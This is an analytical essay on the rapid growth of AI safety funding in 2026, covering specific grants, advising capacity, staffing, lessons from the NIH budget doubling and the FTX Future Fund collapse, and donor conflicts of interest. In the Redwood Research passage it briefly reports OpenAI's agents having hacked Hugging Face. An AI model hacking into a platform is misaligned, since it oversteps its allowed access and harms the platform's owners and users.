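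Amazon's cloud business agreed to provide up to £5 million in credits on top of the cash, according to CIFAR, one of the Canadian partners. Split equally among 60 projects, the full amount would be about £83,000 per project, enough to run three H200s nonstop for a year at the $4 an hour each assumed earlier. The economists and mathematicians probably need much less, which would leave more for the other projects.

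Advice is harder to expand. Advising 60 projects for two hours a week each would take about 5,500 hours a year, or three people working full time. Helping applicants takes more people, but for a shorter time. If each shortlisted team needed ten hours of an expert's time over four weeks, UK AISI would have needed six full-time experts that month, and a programme ten times as large would need 60.

### More applicants than money

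In the first round, UK AISI received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded about one in 13 applications. It helped the 101 shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before choosing which to fund.

The fund had just over £15 million when the call opened, which would have paid for 33 projects at the eventual average of £450,000. New partners then added £12 million, enough for the other 27. Nearly half of the increase came from OpenAI, which says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading companies. The round clearly had enough applicants. Money probably limited how many projects it could fund, at least until the new partners joined, unless UK AISI lowered its bar to use the extra £12 million.

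The quality of the applications is harder to judge. UK AISI assessed them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and the team's ability. These criteria are reasonable for choosing proposals, but they don't measure what the research eventually achieves. A call offering up to £1 million per project will also attract some academics who mainly need money and can describe their existing work as alignment research.

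We also can't tell how much the help with proposals improved them. About 59% of the shortlisted teams won a grant, but UK AISI had already picked them from the top eighth of applicants, so many might have won without the help. It is too early to judge the research itself, because some projects may not have had a postdoc until September 2026.

UK AISI hasn't explained why the second round it promised for the summer didn't open, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. By then the alignment team that ran the first round had lost Geoffrey Irving and at least two other researchers to Resolution. Henry de Zoete became UK AISI's new director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Either change could have interrupted the programme, or the government may have had other plans for the money.

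The departures matter even if they had nothing to do with the second round. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists mentoring by UK AISI's leading scientists in the package. Unlike the cloud credits, the mentoring loses value when a scientist resigns, unless UK AISI finds someone else with the same knowledge.

### How to test a bundle

There is no known controlled comparison of bundled grants with plain ones in AI safety. A funder could run one during its next large call. Suppose 120 proposals clear the bar and all need compute and advice. The funder assigns them at random to four groups of 30:

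- money only
- money and cloud credits
- money and an adviser
- money, credits and an adviser

Each project should cost the funder the same amount, so teams without credits or an adviser would get extra cash. Otherwise, projects with the bundle might do better only because they received more. After two years, reviewers would score each project's results without knowing which group it was in. The funder would also record how soon each team started work and how much of its money it had spent.

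It could then compare 60 projects that had an adviser with 60 that didn't, and do the same for compute credits. Even with 120 projects, the test would reliably detect only large effects. If half of the projects without an adviser produced good work, about three-quarters of those with one would have to do so for the test to reliably detect the difference. To detect a smaller benefit, or an additional benefit from combining advice with compute, several funders would have to pool their calls for proposals.

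Testing the help with proposals would be quicker. The AI Security Institute also assigns a research sponsor to shortlisted applicants in its Challenge Fund, usually for about two weeks of revisions. It could give sponsors to a random half of the shortlist, then ask a panel to score all the proposals without knowing which teams had help. Higher scores wouldn't guarantee better research, but if the sponsored proposals scored no higher than the rest, sponsors could spend that time advising teams that had already won grants.

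### The large grants of 2026

A large organisation can provide its own bundled support, with researchers sharing engineers, security staff, lawyers and a compute budget. If secure offices and systems cost $3 million a year, that is $500,000 per person in a group of six, but only $50,000 per person in an organisation of 60.

Resolution gives security as one reason for its planned size, since AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an organisation that can't protect them. It also expects different kinds of alignment theory to fill gaps in one another. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will have few chances to do so if superintelligence arrives in a few years. Irving also argued to 80,000 Hours for running several lines of research together, because spending more and more compute on a single line usually brings sharply falling returns.

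| Recipient | Award from Coefficient Giving | Plan | Where the people come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | 40–80 staff within two years | Founders from UK AISI and Timaeus |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Expand its existing research | Existing team, plus any recruits |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Roughly triple its capacity | Existing team, plus recruits |
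| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million initially | Up to 30 mathematicians for a semester | Mostly university mathematics departments |

The four awards total about $308 million, nearly a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Resolution's award is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

Making $52 million of Resolution's award depend on hiring and compute needs is sensible because it is unclear how much the organisation can absorb. If Resolution grows steadily from ten staff to 60 over two years, it will employ 35 people on average. At $500,000 per person per year, staff would cost $35 million over the two years, about a third of the $108 million Resolution is certain to get. The rest could pay for compute, security and later years.

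Redwood's grant could pay for more researchers, more compute or higher salaries. Coefficient Giving says only that the money will let Redwood scale up its work, and cites the grant as an example of grantmakers encouraging an organisation to propose bigger plans. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such investigations need people who already understand these systems, so a bigger budget may not make it easy to do several at once.

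Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, a third of the $68 million grant. This looks like the first of three annual payments, so most of the grant is committed but not yet paid. The page also lists $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving between April 2025 and July 2026. If that covered the 18 months before the new grant, Epoch AI was receiving about $7.9 million a year, and the new rate is almost three times as high. That fits Epoch AI's plan to triple its capacity without a big increase in cost per employee.

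### New people or the same people?

When a new organisation hires from another safety organisation, it starts a chain of vacancies. The chain ends when someone from outside the field takes one of the jobs, or when a post stays empty, in which case one team has grown and another has shrunk.

Irving's move from UK AISI to Resolution began one of these chains. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded in June and its grant was announced in July. The grant probably didn't cause the departure, because Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, written before the launch, gives family reasons for leaving UK AISI and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. Irving stayed on as an adviser and invited experienced research directors to apply for the vacant job. If someone from another field takes it, AI safety will have gained a senior researcher.

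Without the grant, Irving might have run a smaller non-profit or gone back to an AI company. A return seems less likely, because Irving now thinks that company safety teams pursue too narrow a range of ideas and that independent research matters more than Irving thought when leaving DeepMind. The grant has probably affected how many people Irving can lead more than whether Irving works on alignment.

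Resolution's other founders haven't enlarged the field yet either. Of the seven it names, three came from UK AISI and four from Timaeus, which already studied alignment. One of the four, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus, and Resolution hopes to attract more people like him. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it wants strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, as well as machine learning engineers, and that the Alignment Project had also bet on people from outside the field. Irving thinks theorists could make progress within six months to a year if they only need to find better definitions and can do so without decades of new mathematics.

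Suppose Resolution reaches 60 staff, 15 of them from UK AISI and Timaeus. If 30 of the other 45 come from outside AI safety, the field grows by 30. If all 45 come from safety organisations that can't replace them, the field doesn't grow, though the 60 may still do better work together. Resolution pays well above usual university and non-profit salaries, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That should help it recruit outsiders but will also attract researchers from smaller safety groups.

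Resolution acknowledges that founding teams already lack experienced researchers and that it may make this shortage worse. It also doesn't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. A junior researcher may therefore lose a potential supervisor to Resolution and be unable to follow them there. To limit the damage, Resolution will set aside a small budget for grants to other researchers and for services that the whole field uses.

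Tsimerman's institute is the clearest case of bringing new people into the field. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it will bring up to 30 members of university mathematics departments to the Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced models. Tsimerman, its scientific director, has also taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

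If the first $10 million paid for a single group of 30 mathematicians, it would cost about $333,000 per person for half a year. That is expensive for 15 researcher-years from people still learning the subject, but it could be good value if ten of them went on to spend half their time on AI safety. The field would gain the equivalent of five full-time senior researchers, many with students, while their universities kept paying their salaries. If all 30 returned to their previous research, the institute would have added very little.

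### Where will the founders come from?

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to start new organisations. It invites "philanthropic founders" to build things that no market will pay for, and compares them to the people who created air-accident investigators and medical regulators. The project uses talent scouts, pitch days and workshops, and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

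The bounty is a form of active grantmaking in which scouts do some of the grantmaker's searching. It should help Coefficient Giving reach people its staff don't know. It might also encourage scouts to recommend anyone likeable and available, so it would be better to base the payment on how the organisation does in its first year than on whether it gets a grant.

Coefficient Giving especially hopes to recruit from the leading AI companies. Engineers who leave product teams there would add to the field. Founders from the companies' safety teams already work in it, so they would enlarge it only if they hired people from outside.

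Founders of small organisations don't seem so rare. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* describes the groups that came out of a single round of Catalyze, an incubator that helps people find co-founders and start work. Their projects range from testing how AI systems behave over days or weeks to running fellowships for staff at AI companies. But few people who can start a two-person project have also led 60 people, and a funder that wants to award tens of millions at a time needs leaders who can run an organisation of that size.

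### Managers and operations staff

As an organisation grows, coordinating its staff takes more work. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its $50 million grant, and it aims to have 18 by the end of the year. The number of pairs of colleagues has risen from three to 66 and would reach 153 with 18 staff, so they can no longer keep each other informed just by talking. Kairos is now setting up an operations team and giving each of its main programmes its own staff. It also plans to hire research managers to support newer mentors at SPAR, its part-time research programme. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

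The grant gives Kairos $25 million a year, or about $1.4 million for each of its 18 employees. Much of this will presumably go to student groups, workshops and participants, which lets a small staff use a lot of money. But the staff still have to choose the participants, arrange the events and notice when a programme isn't working.

In April, Kairos argued that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists (such as programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders) than of researchers. By one count that spring, there were about seven fellowships for non-research careers, with around 300 participants expected in 2026, a small fraction of the number in research fellowships. Recruiters reported that research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs could attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who met the basic requirements. These reports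 came partly from people launching a programme for generalists, who had a reason to emphasise the need.

A small interview study from the same period had more mixed results. Two people trying to move into such jobs contacted about 20 organisations, held seven interviews with senior staff and received one written reply. Most participants worked in fieldbuilding or governance. One, at a small, established research organisation, said hiring operations staff wasn't a major problem because a personal referral had recently solved it. Someone who matched candidates with jobs said about half the AI safety roles they handled each year involved operations or similar work.

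Several participants said that plenty of motivated junior generalists wanted to enter the field, but few candidates had spent years running teams, managing budgets or dealing with government. They thought an experienced professional could usually learn enough about AI safety within weeks, whereas a junior generalist would need years to acquire the professional's judgement. A senior hire with no background in AI safety had quickly made one organisation much more efficient. But participants disagreed about whether a research manager could learn the subject as quickly.

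Hiring habits may cause part of the shortage. Most participants relied on personal connections, and they disagreed about whether commitment to AI safety or professional skill mattered more, so one organisation could reject an experienced charity manager whom another would want. Organisations also promoted researchers into management because they had nobody else, and at least one had to correct decisions made by people without operations experience. Eight responses are too few to show how common these problems are, especially since the interviewers expected to find a shortage.

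Hiring another manager may not help much if an organisation keeps poor records. One participant who joined a six-year-old organisation had to ask a series of former employees how it had made earlier decisions. A funder might help an organisation like that by paying someone to write down its procedures before it doubles in size.

Senior managers, like researchers, can move between organisations within the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) hired its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, from UK AISI, where she had worked on strategy while the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety recruited its new president, Devin Kim, from outside the field, where Kim had been a leader at the AI company xAI (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Both hires may be excellent, but the first means UK AISI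 has to replace someone who knew how to manage rapid growth.

Funders can also reduce the number of managers that new organisations need. Kairos plans to open an incubator in early 2027 that will make it easier to run a non-profit project and give its founders practical help. If ten small projects each need a tenth of a finance manager, one employee could serve them all. This kind of bundling should be easier to expand than research advice, because a finance manager doesn't have to be an expert in alignment.

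### The risk of relying on one funder

Large grants save grantmakers' time. If Coefficient Giving had divided Resolution's $160 million into grants of the Alignment Project's average size, about $600,000, it would have had to find roughly 265 projects. At 40 hours each, investigating them would have taken one person almost six years. Instead, Resolution went from its first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

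But 265 teams would have tried a wider range of ideas, and one team's mistake would have put only $600,000 at risk. Resolution hopes to preserve some of that variety by letting several research directors choose their own direction, team culture and recruits. However, they will all report to Irving and share the organisation's reputation and main source of funding. A serious management failure could disrupt all their research at once.

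Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, although Resolution intends to find others once it has results. Epoch AI is older but depends on Coefficient Giving almost as heavily. The donations whose amounts Epoch AI publishes on its website total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving gave more than 95% of that. The list leaves out small gifts and income from commercial contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower.

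A dominant funder can shape an organisation's plans even if it never threatens to withdraw its money. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion. That advice may well have been good, but if a funder gives several grantees similar advice and is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and their staff may hesitate to say so publicly.

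Few other funders could take over grants of this size. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October, more than half the maximum that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give to all its grantees in 2026. FAR.AI is safer because several funders contributed to its $30 million (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). If one of them left, FAR.AI would have more time to find a replacement. But satisfying several funders takes up its senior staff's time.

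Coefficient Giving could reduce the danger without making its grants smaller. It could promise to decide on each renewal a year before the money runs out, and to pay for an orderly closure if it decides not to renew. It could also offer to match donations from new funders, which would give organisations a reason to look for them while their budgets are still secure.

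## What happens when funding grows faster than the field?

Funding has risen suddenly in other sciences, and economists have studied what the money bought. AI safety funding also rose suddenly in 2022, when a large new funder opened in February, but that funder collapsed in November.

### When extra money becomes higher pay

An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. If a 10% rise in pay increases the number of researchers by 2%, the elasticity of supply is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.

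Suppose a field employs 500 researchers at $200,000 each, for a payroll of $100 million, and funders raise pay by 10% to $220,000. If the elasticity of labor supply is 0.2, ten more people join. The payroll rises by $12.2 million, of which $10 million goes to the existing 500 researchers. If the elasticity is 2, 100 more people join and the payroll rises by $32 million, of which the existing researchers still get $10 million.

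In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested this on American research spending, using pay data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay attracts few extra scientists. Government spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. According to Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil and chemical engineers, who do little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it more likely that government spending caused the increase.

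Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government funding buys may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent benefit is higher pay for the same people. Companies without government funding also have to pay the higher salaries, so they can afford less research.

AI safety employs very few people compared with American science, and it can recruit from a huge pool of programmers and mathematicians. The supply of junior researchers is therefore probably much more elastic than in Goolsbee's data. MATS, for example, turned away about 94% of its applicants in the summer of 2026. AI companies also influence the going rate for machine learning researchers more than safety funders do. But the supply of people who can supervise is a lot like the supply Goolsbee studied. If several well-funded organisations bid for the same few dozen supervisors,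 most of the extra money will go to people already in the field, and small groups with other funders will have to match the offers or lose staff.

### The doubling of a health research budget

The annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the rise at 76% after inflation, compared with 40% over the decade before. Growth fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. Because the costs of biomedical research kept rising, the budget lost about 11% of its purchasing power.

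Freeman and Van Reenen used the agency's records to track applications for its standard grant to individual scientists, which a young biologist usually needs to run a laboratory.

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from people new to the grant | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people funded before | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Their success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

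Applications kept rising after funding stopped growing, because scientists who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals. The average number of proposals behind each new award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007. That left scientists less time for research and for reviewing one another's proposals.

Newcomers can struggle to get funding even when the budget never falls. Imagine an agency that spends $100 million a year on four-year grants. A quarter of the grants start each year, so it has $25 million a year for new ones. If its budget jumps to $200 million and stays there, it has $125 million for new grants in the first year but only $25 million in each of the next three, because the rest is already promised to earlier grantees. A student who joins during the boom and finishes training a year later finds a fifth as much money for new grants as when they joined.

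During the actual doubling, the number of postdocs rose quickly, while the number of scientists running their own laboratories barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s got academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s could expect an academic research post. This imbalance began before the doubling, as the ratio of postdocs to tenured life scientists had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, but little of the new money went towards fixing it.

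It is unclear whether the doubling produced more science. The number of American biomedical papers grew at about the same rate as before, but Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows how many there would have been without the doubling, and that a count of papers can miss improvements in quality.

Freeman and Van Reenen argue for slower growth on the grounds that disruption rises faster than the size of a change. As an illustration, suppose the disruption in any year equals the square of the number of laboratories that open. Opening five at once causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes only five. The slow route avoids 20 units of disruption but provides ten fewer laboratory-years of research over the five years (15 instead of 25), so it is better only if a laboratory-year in that period is worth less than two units. Freeman and Van Reenen wanted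 a permanently larger research system and had no deadline in mind. Someone who thinks the next five years matter far more than the five after them could accept their model and still open all the laboratories at once.

Public research money also seems to pay off well over the long run. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined innovation and productivity after every significant postwar change in research funding at five American agencies. They estimate returns of 140 to 210% on research outside defence. Congress often changes research budgets abruptly, so abrupt growth can't have wasted most of the money. The estimate doesn't show whether steadier growth would have done better.

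Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold in two years, far faster than the NIH budget did. Unlike Congress, it can promise money several years ahead, which should make any slowdown easier to plan for. People who leave AI safety also have better options than a biologist who has spent years as a postdoc, although the field still loses them if they join an AI company's product team. The awards of August 2026 will start to run out in 2028. If Coefficient Giving's budget has merely stopped growing by then, renewals could take up most of it, leaving little for the people now in fellowships, who would be looking for new grants.

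### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A targeted call for proposals is meant to draw researchers to a topic as well as pay for their work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how hard it is to draw them, using NIH calls for proposals on specific topics. The NIH also accepts proposals on almost any medical subject, so scientists can ignore these calls and still apply for money.

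Myers measured how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's past papers. An algorithm scored two documents as similar if they often mentioned the same rare topics. Myers then looked at which scientists applied to which calls, allowing for how many competitors each could expect.

Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept work that was one standard deviation less similar to what they had done before. In practice this is a small step. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project of average similarity would be a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. Moving from the first of these projects to the second takes the fourfold increase, though an outsider might not see much difference between them. Marginal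 Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000, close to the average NIH grant at the time.

Expected funding is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of getting it. An applicant to the Alignment Project had about a 7.5% chance of an award that averaged £450,000, so their expected funding was roughly £34,000. UK AISI could quadruple that by raising the average award to £1.8 million or by funding 30% of applicants. Either would cost four times as much, and better odds would attract more applicants, which would lower the odds again.

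Funders might spend less by changing what the call asks for than by raising the budget. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the topic's closeness to researchers' existing work influenced who applied much more than the size of the budget did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Economists can keep most of their tools if a call asks them to apply mechanism design to AI agents, as the King's College London project does. If it asked them to study the inside of language models instead, the funder would have to pay them much more or would get few of them.

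Some of this applies poorly to AI safety. Biomedical scientists have to buy equipment for a new topic, and a single item often costs over $100,000, whereas a theorist can start on AI safety with a laptop. People at the start of their careers also have less to give up by switching. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", topics on which nobody holds a grant. Scientists may have good reasons to avoid those topics, in which case the estimate would overstate the cost of switching to a popular one. The estimate is probably most relevant to established academics, the people AI safety most needs as supervisors.

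Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted calls. An AI safety funder could check for the same effect by comparing the track records of applicants to its targeted calls with those of its other applicants.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund belonged to the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. When the fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. It supported AI safety, biosecurity and other work meant to protect humanity's long-term future.

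By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with a handful of staff. The staff chose 25 of these, for about $73 million. Another 69, worth about $26 million, came from an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. Regrantors made the other 168, for about $31 million. Funders are using much the same mixture in 2026 of a few very large awards by professional staff and many small ones by other people.

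Well before the present boom, the fund showed that a new donor could commit over $100 million in four months. It closed before anyone could learn much about how good its choices were.

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and the exchange couldn't pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

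Some grantees never received salaries they had been promised. Others had received their money but didn't know whether they could keep it. American bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover certain payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and the fund was only nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. In 2023 the FTX estate went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. An organisation in that position has to choose between spending money it may have to return and keeping it in the bank while its staff wait.

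Grantees who looked for other funding found less of it, because Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields soon after the collapse and raised its funding bar. Within days, more people were applying for less money, as had happened more slowly to biologists after 2003.

Nobody seems to have properly counted the people affected. In a 2026 discussion of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, someone who remembered the episode guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career sacrifices that were sensible only while the FTX money lasted. Many had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations. The guess is plausible for all the fund's causes together, given 262 awards, but some awards went to existing organisations, and some recipients gave up nothing to take them.

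Fraud destroyed FTX, and nothing suggests that Anthropic or Coefficient Giving has a similar problem. But in each case, a lot of charitable money depends on the value of one company or industry. FTX's collapse also shows that committed money is only as safe as the funder's finances, and that even money in a grantee's account can be at risk.

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest a partial remedy for less extreme cases. Each grant would include an extra payment towards a stabilisation fund, which the recipient could use only to keep researchers employed when funding levels off. If Kairos put a tenth of its $50 million award into such a fund, the $5 million would cover about ten weeks of planned spending, which is long enough to find some people other jobs but not to replace a major funder.

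### Is a dollar worth more now or in two years?

Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for hurrying. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, so there may be little time left for useful work. It also expects more donors, and argues that organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans. On that view, money today is worth more than the same amount in two years, partly because it helps organisations prepare to use later donations well.

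The calendar-time argument is strongest for new organisations. Suppose one takes two years to reach full size. If it were funded at the end of 2026, it would reach full size at the end of 2028. Funding it two years later would delay that to the end of 2030. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2029, the earlier grant would have paid for a year of work at full size and the later one for none, even if the later grant were larger.

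A donor might still prefer to save. Investments may grow, and a donor who waits will know which research directions worked. The field should also have more supervisors by then, so new staff get better guidance. AI agents may make much of the research cheaper, in which case a dollar in 2028 could buy several times as many experiments as it does now.

To compare these arguments, take a deliberately simple example. Let a dollar spent on good work in two years' time be worth 1. A dollar spent now is worth only *q*, because the best projects already have funding and the new ones have less experienced staff. Saved money earns a return of *r* a year. Let *p* be the chance that work paid for in two years comes too late, in a world where the same work paid for now would have been in time. Then spending now is better if

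*q* > (1 + *r*)² × (1 − *p*).

In the starting case, *q* is 0.6, *r* is 5% and *p* is 20%. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Value of spending now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.60 | 0.88 | Wait |
| New projects are 90% as good | 0.90 | 0.88 | Spend now, just |
| 50% chance of being too late | 0.60 | 0.55 | Spend now |
| Investments return 15% a year | 0.60 | 1.06 | Wait |
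| Research costs halve in two years | 0.60 | 1.76 | Wait |
| Each dollar now adds 0.4 to later work | 0.92 | 0.88 | Spend now, just |

If projects funded now are only 60% as good as later ones would be, a donor should spend now only if they put the chance of being too late above about 46%. That threshold falls as the gap in quality narrows. If projects funded now are just as good, a 10% chance is enough to justify spending. Mendel judged that impact per dollar held steady as Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled. If that is right, even people who doubt that transformative AI is close have reason to spend quickly. But impact per dollar may not have held steady in 2026, after a much larger rise.

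The value of *q* should include any harm to existing work. Suppose funders add $50 million of new projects, each 60% as good as a typical existing one, to a field that spends $100 million. The new projects add $30 million worth of work at the old standard. If they also take up so much of supervisors' time that existing research gets 10% worse, the field loses $10 million worth, and the net gain is only $20 million, or 0.4 per dollar. The donor would then need a 64% chance of being too late to justify spending. Goolsbee's result also implies a lower *q*, since money that only raises pay buys no research.

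The halving of costs seems to be the best reason to wait, but only for work that AI can do. Funders could hold back the money for routine experiments and still pay now for people to learn how to design and check them.

The last row of the table represents Coefficient Giving's hope that early spending will make later spending more effective. That benefit shrinks as the deadline gets closer, because it depends on later work being done in time. In the example, an addition of 0.4 is worth 0.32 when *p* is 20% and 0.2 when *p* is 50%. A grantmaker who expects transformative AI within two years should give more to existing teams and less to training, because someone who starts now will still be learning when it arrives. Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan specifically for the next few years, while its other AI teams allow for a range of dates. It also thinks most of its AI work would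 be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

Finished research can take a long time to have an effect. Clancy reports in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a 1% increase in the stock of American government research tends to be followed 8 to 15 years later by a 0.2% rise in national productivity. The delay should be far shorter for much safety research, because an AI company could adopt a better training method within months, though perhaps not for basic theory that starts from nothing.

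A funder can compromise between spending and saving by promising money now and paying it in 2028 if the organisation has hired well. The organisation can then plan, rent an office and start recruiting without having to fill its posts with whoever is available this year. Coefficient Giving's award to Resolution partly works this way.

Donors who save also need a plan for when to stop. American donor-advised funds held over $326 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and in any one year more than a third of the accounts make no grants. Donors have usually already received the tax deduction, so they are under little pressure to choose a charity. Someone who puts $10 million into such an account to wait for better opportunities may still be waiting after transformative AI arrives. They could avoid this by, for example, deciding in advance to give away at least a quarter each year, or naming an adviser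 who can make grants if the donor hasn't by 2028.

### Weak projects and familiar names

When money is plentiful, researchers can also gain more by finding out what funders like than by improving their work. Grantmakers with little time will tend to choose people whose names they already know. During the NIH doubling, the most highly funded scientists increased their share of the agency's project grants. The top 1% received 8% of the money in 1998 and close to 10% in recent years. That may partly reflect merit, but it shows that a bigger budget doesn't necessarily reach more people.

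Critics from outside the field's main centres expect AI safety to have the same problem. They point out that people in Lagos or Jakarta already work on AI governance without a salary or a link to a well-known institution, and that funders who usually vet applicants through mutual contacts will miss them. Judging a sample of each applicant's work would reduce the problem, although it takes longer than asking a colleague.

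### Money from people in the AI industry

Much of the expected new money will come from people whose wealth depends on the companies that AI safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Some critics expect donors from Anthropic to favour technical research that AI companies can use, and to neglect campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to development. They fear that a large body of company-friendly research would reassure politicians that the industry has the risks under control.

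Donors can influence research without interfering in it. Researchers who hope to get a grant from Anthropic's staff may choose a topic those staff think is important, or soften their criticism of the company's models. Most people who work at Anthropic also believe that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, and it would be natural for them to give to organisations that agree.

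Gifts of shares create a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluation group receives $20 million in Anthropic shares that it can't yet sell, and then discovers a serious flaw in one of the company's models. If publishing the finding would cut the share price by 10%, the group would lose $2 million. It might publish anyway, but outsiders would have reason to wonder about any findings it didn't publish. A group could instead ask the donor to give the shares to an intermediary that sells them as soon as it can and passes on the cash.

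New donors could also make the field more independent, because so much of its money now comes from one source. According to an estimate from early 2025, Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety and around 80% of many organisations' budgets. It had by then stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might have feelings. Each decision may have been right, but the groups affected had few other funders to turn to.

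Individuals can also pay for things that a private foundation can't. American law bars foundations from funding political campaigns and tightly limits their support for lobbying. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund them. Lobbying groups may therefore appeal to an Anthropic employee who is worried about influencing research, but a group that lobbies on AI with wealth from an AI company will also struggle to persuade people that it is independent.

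Grantees can partly protect themselves by publishing the names of their donors, refusing to give donors early access to results, and capping the share of their budget that comes from people connected with one company. A cap of 20% would let an organisation that raises $10 million a year accept $2 million of that from Anthropic's staff. To take $4 million, it would have to raise another $8 million elsewhere. Such a cap would slow the field's absorption of the new money, and organisations would find it hardest to keep when the donations were largest.
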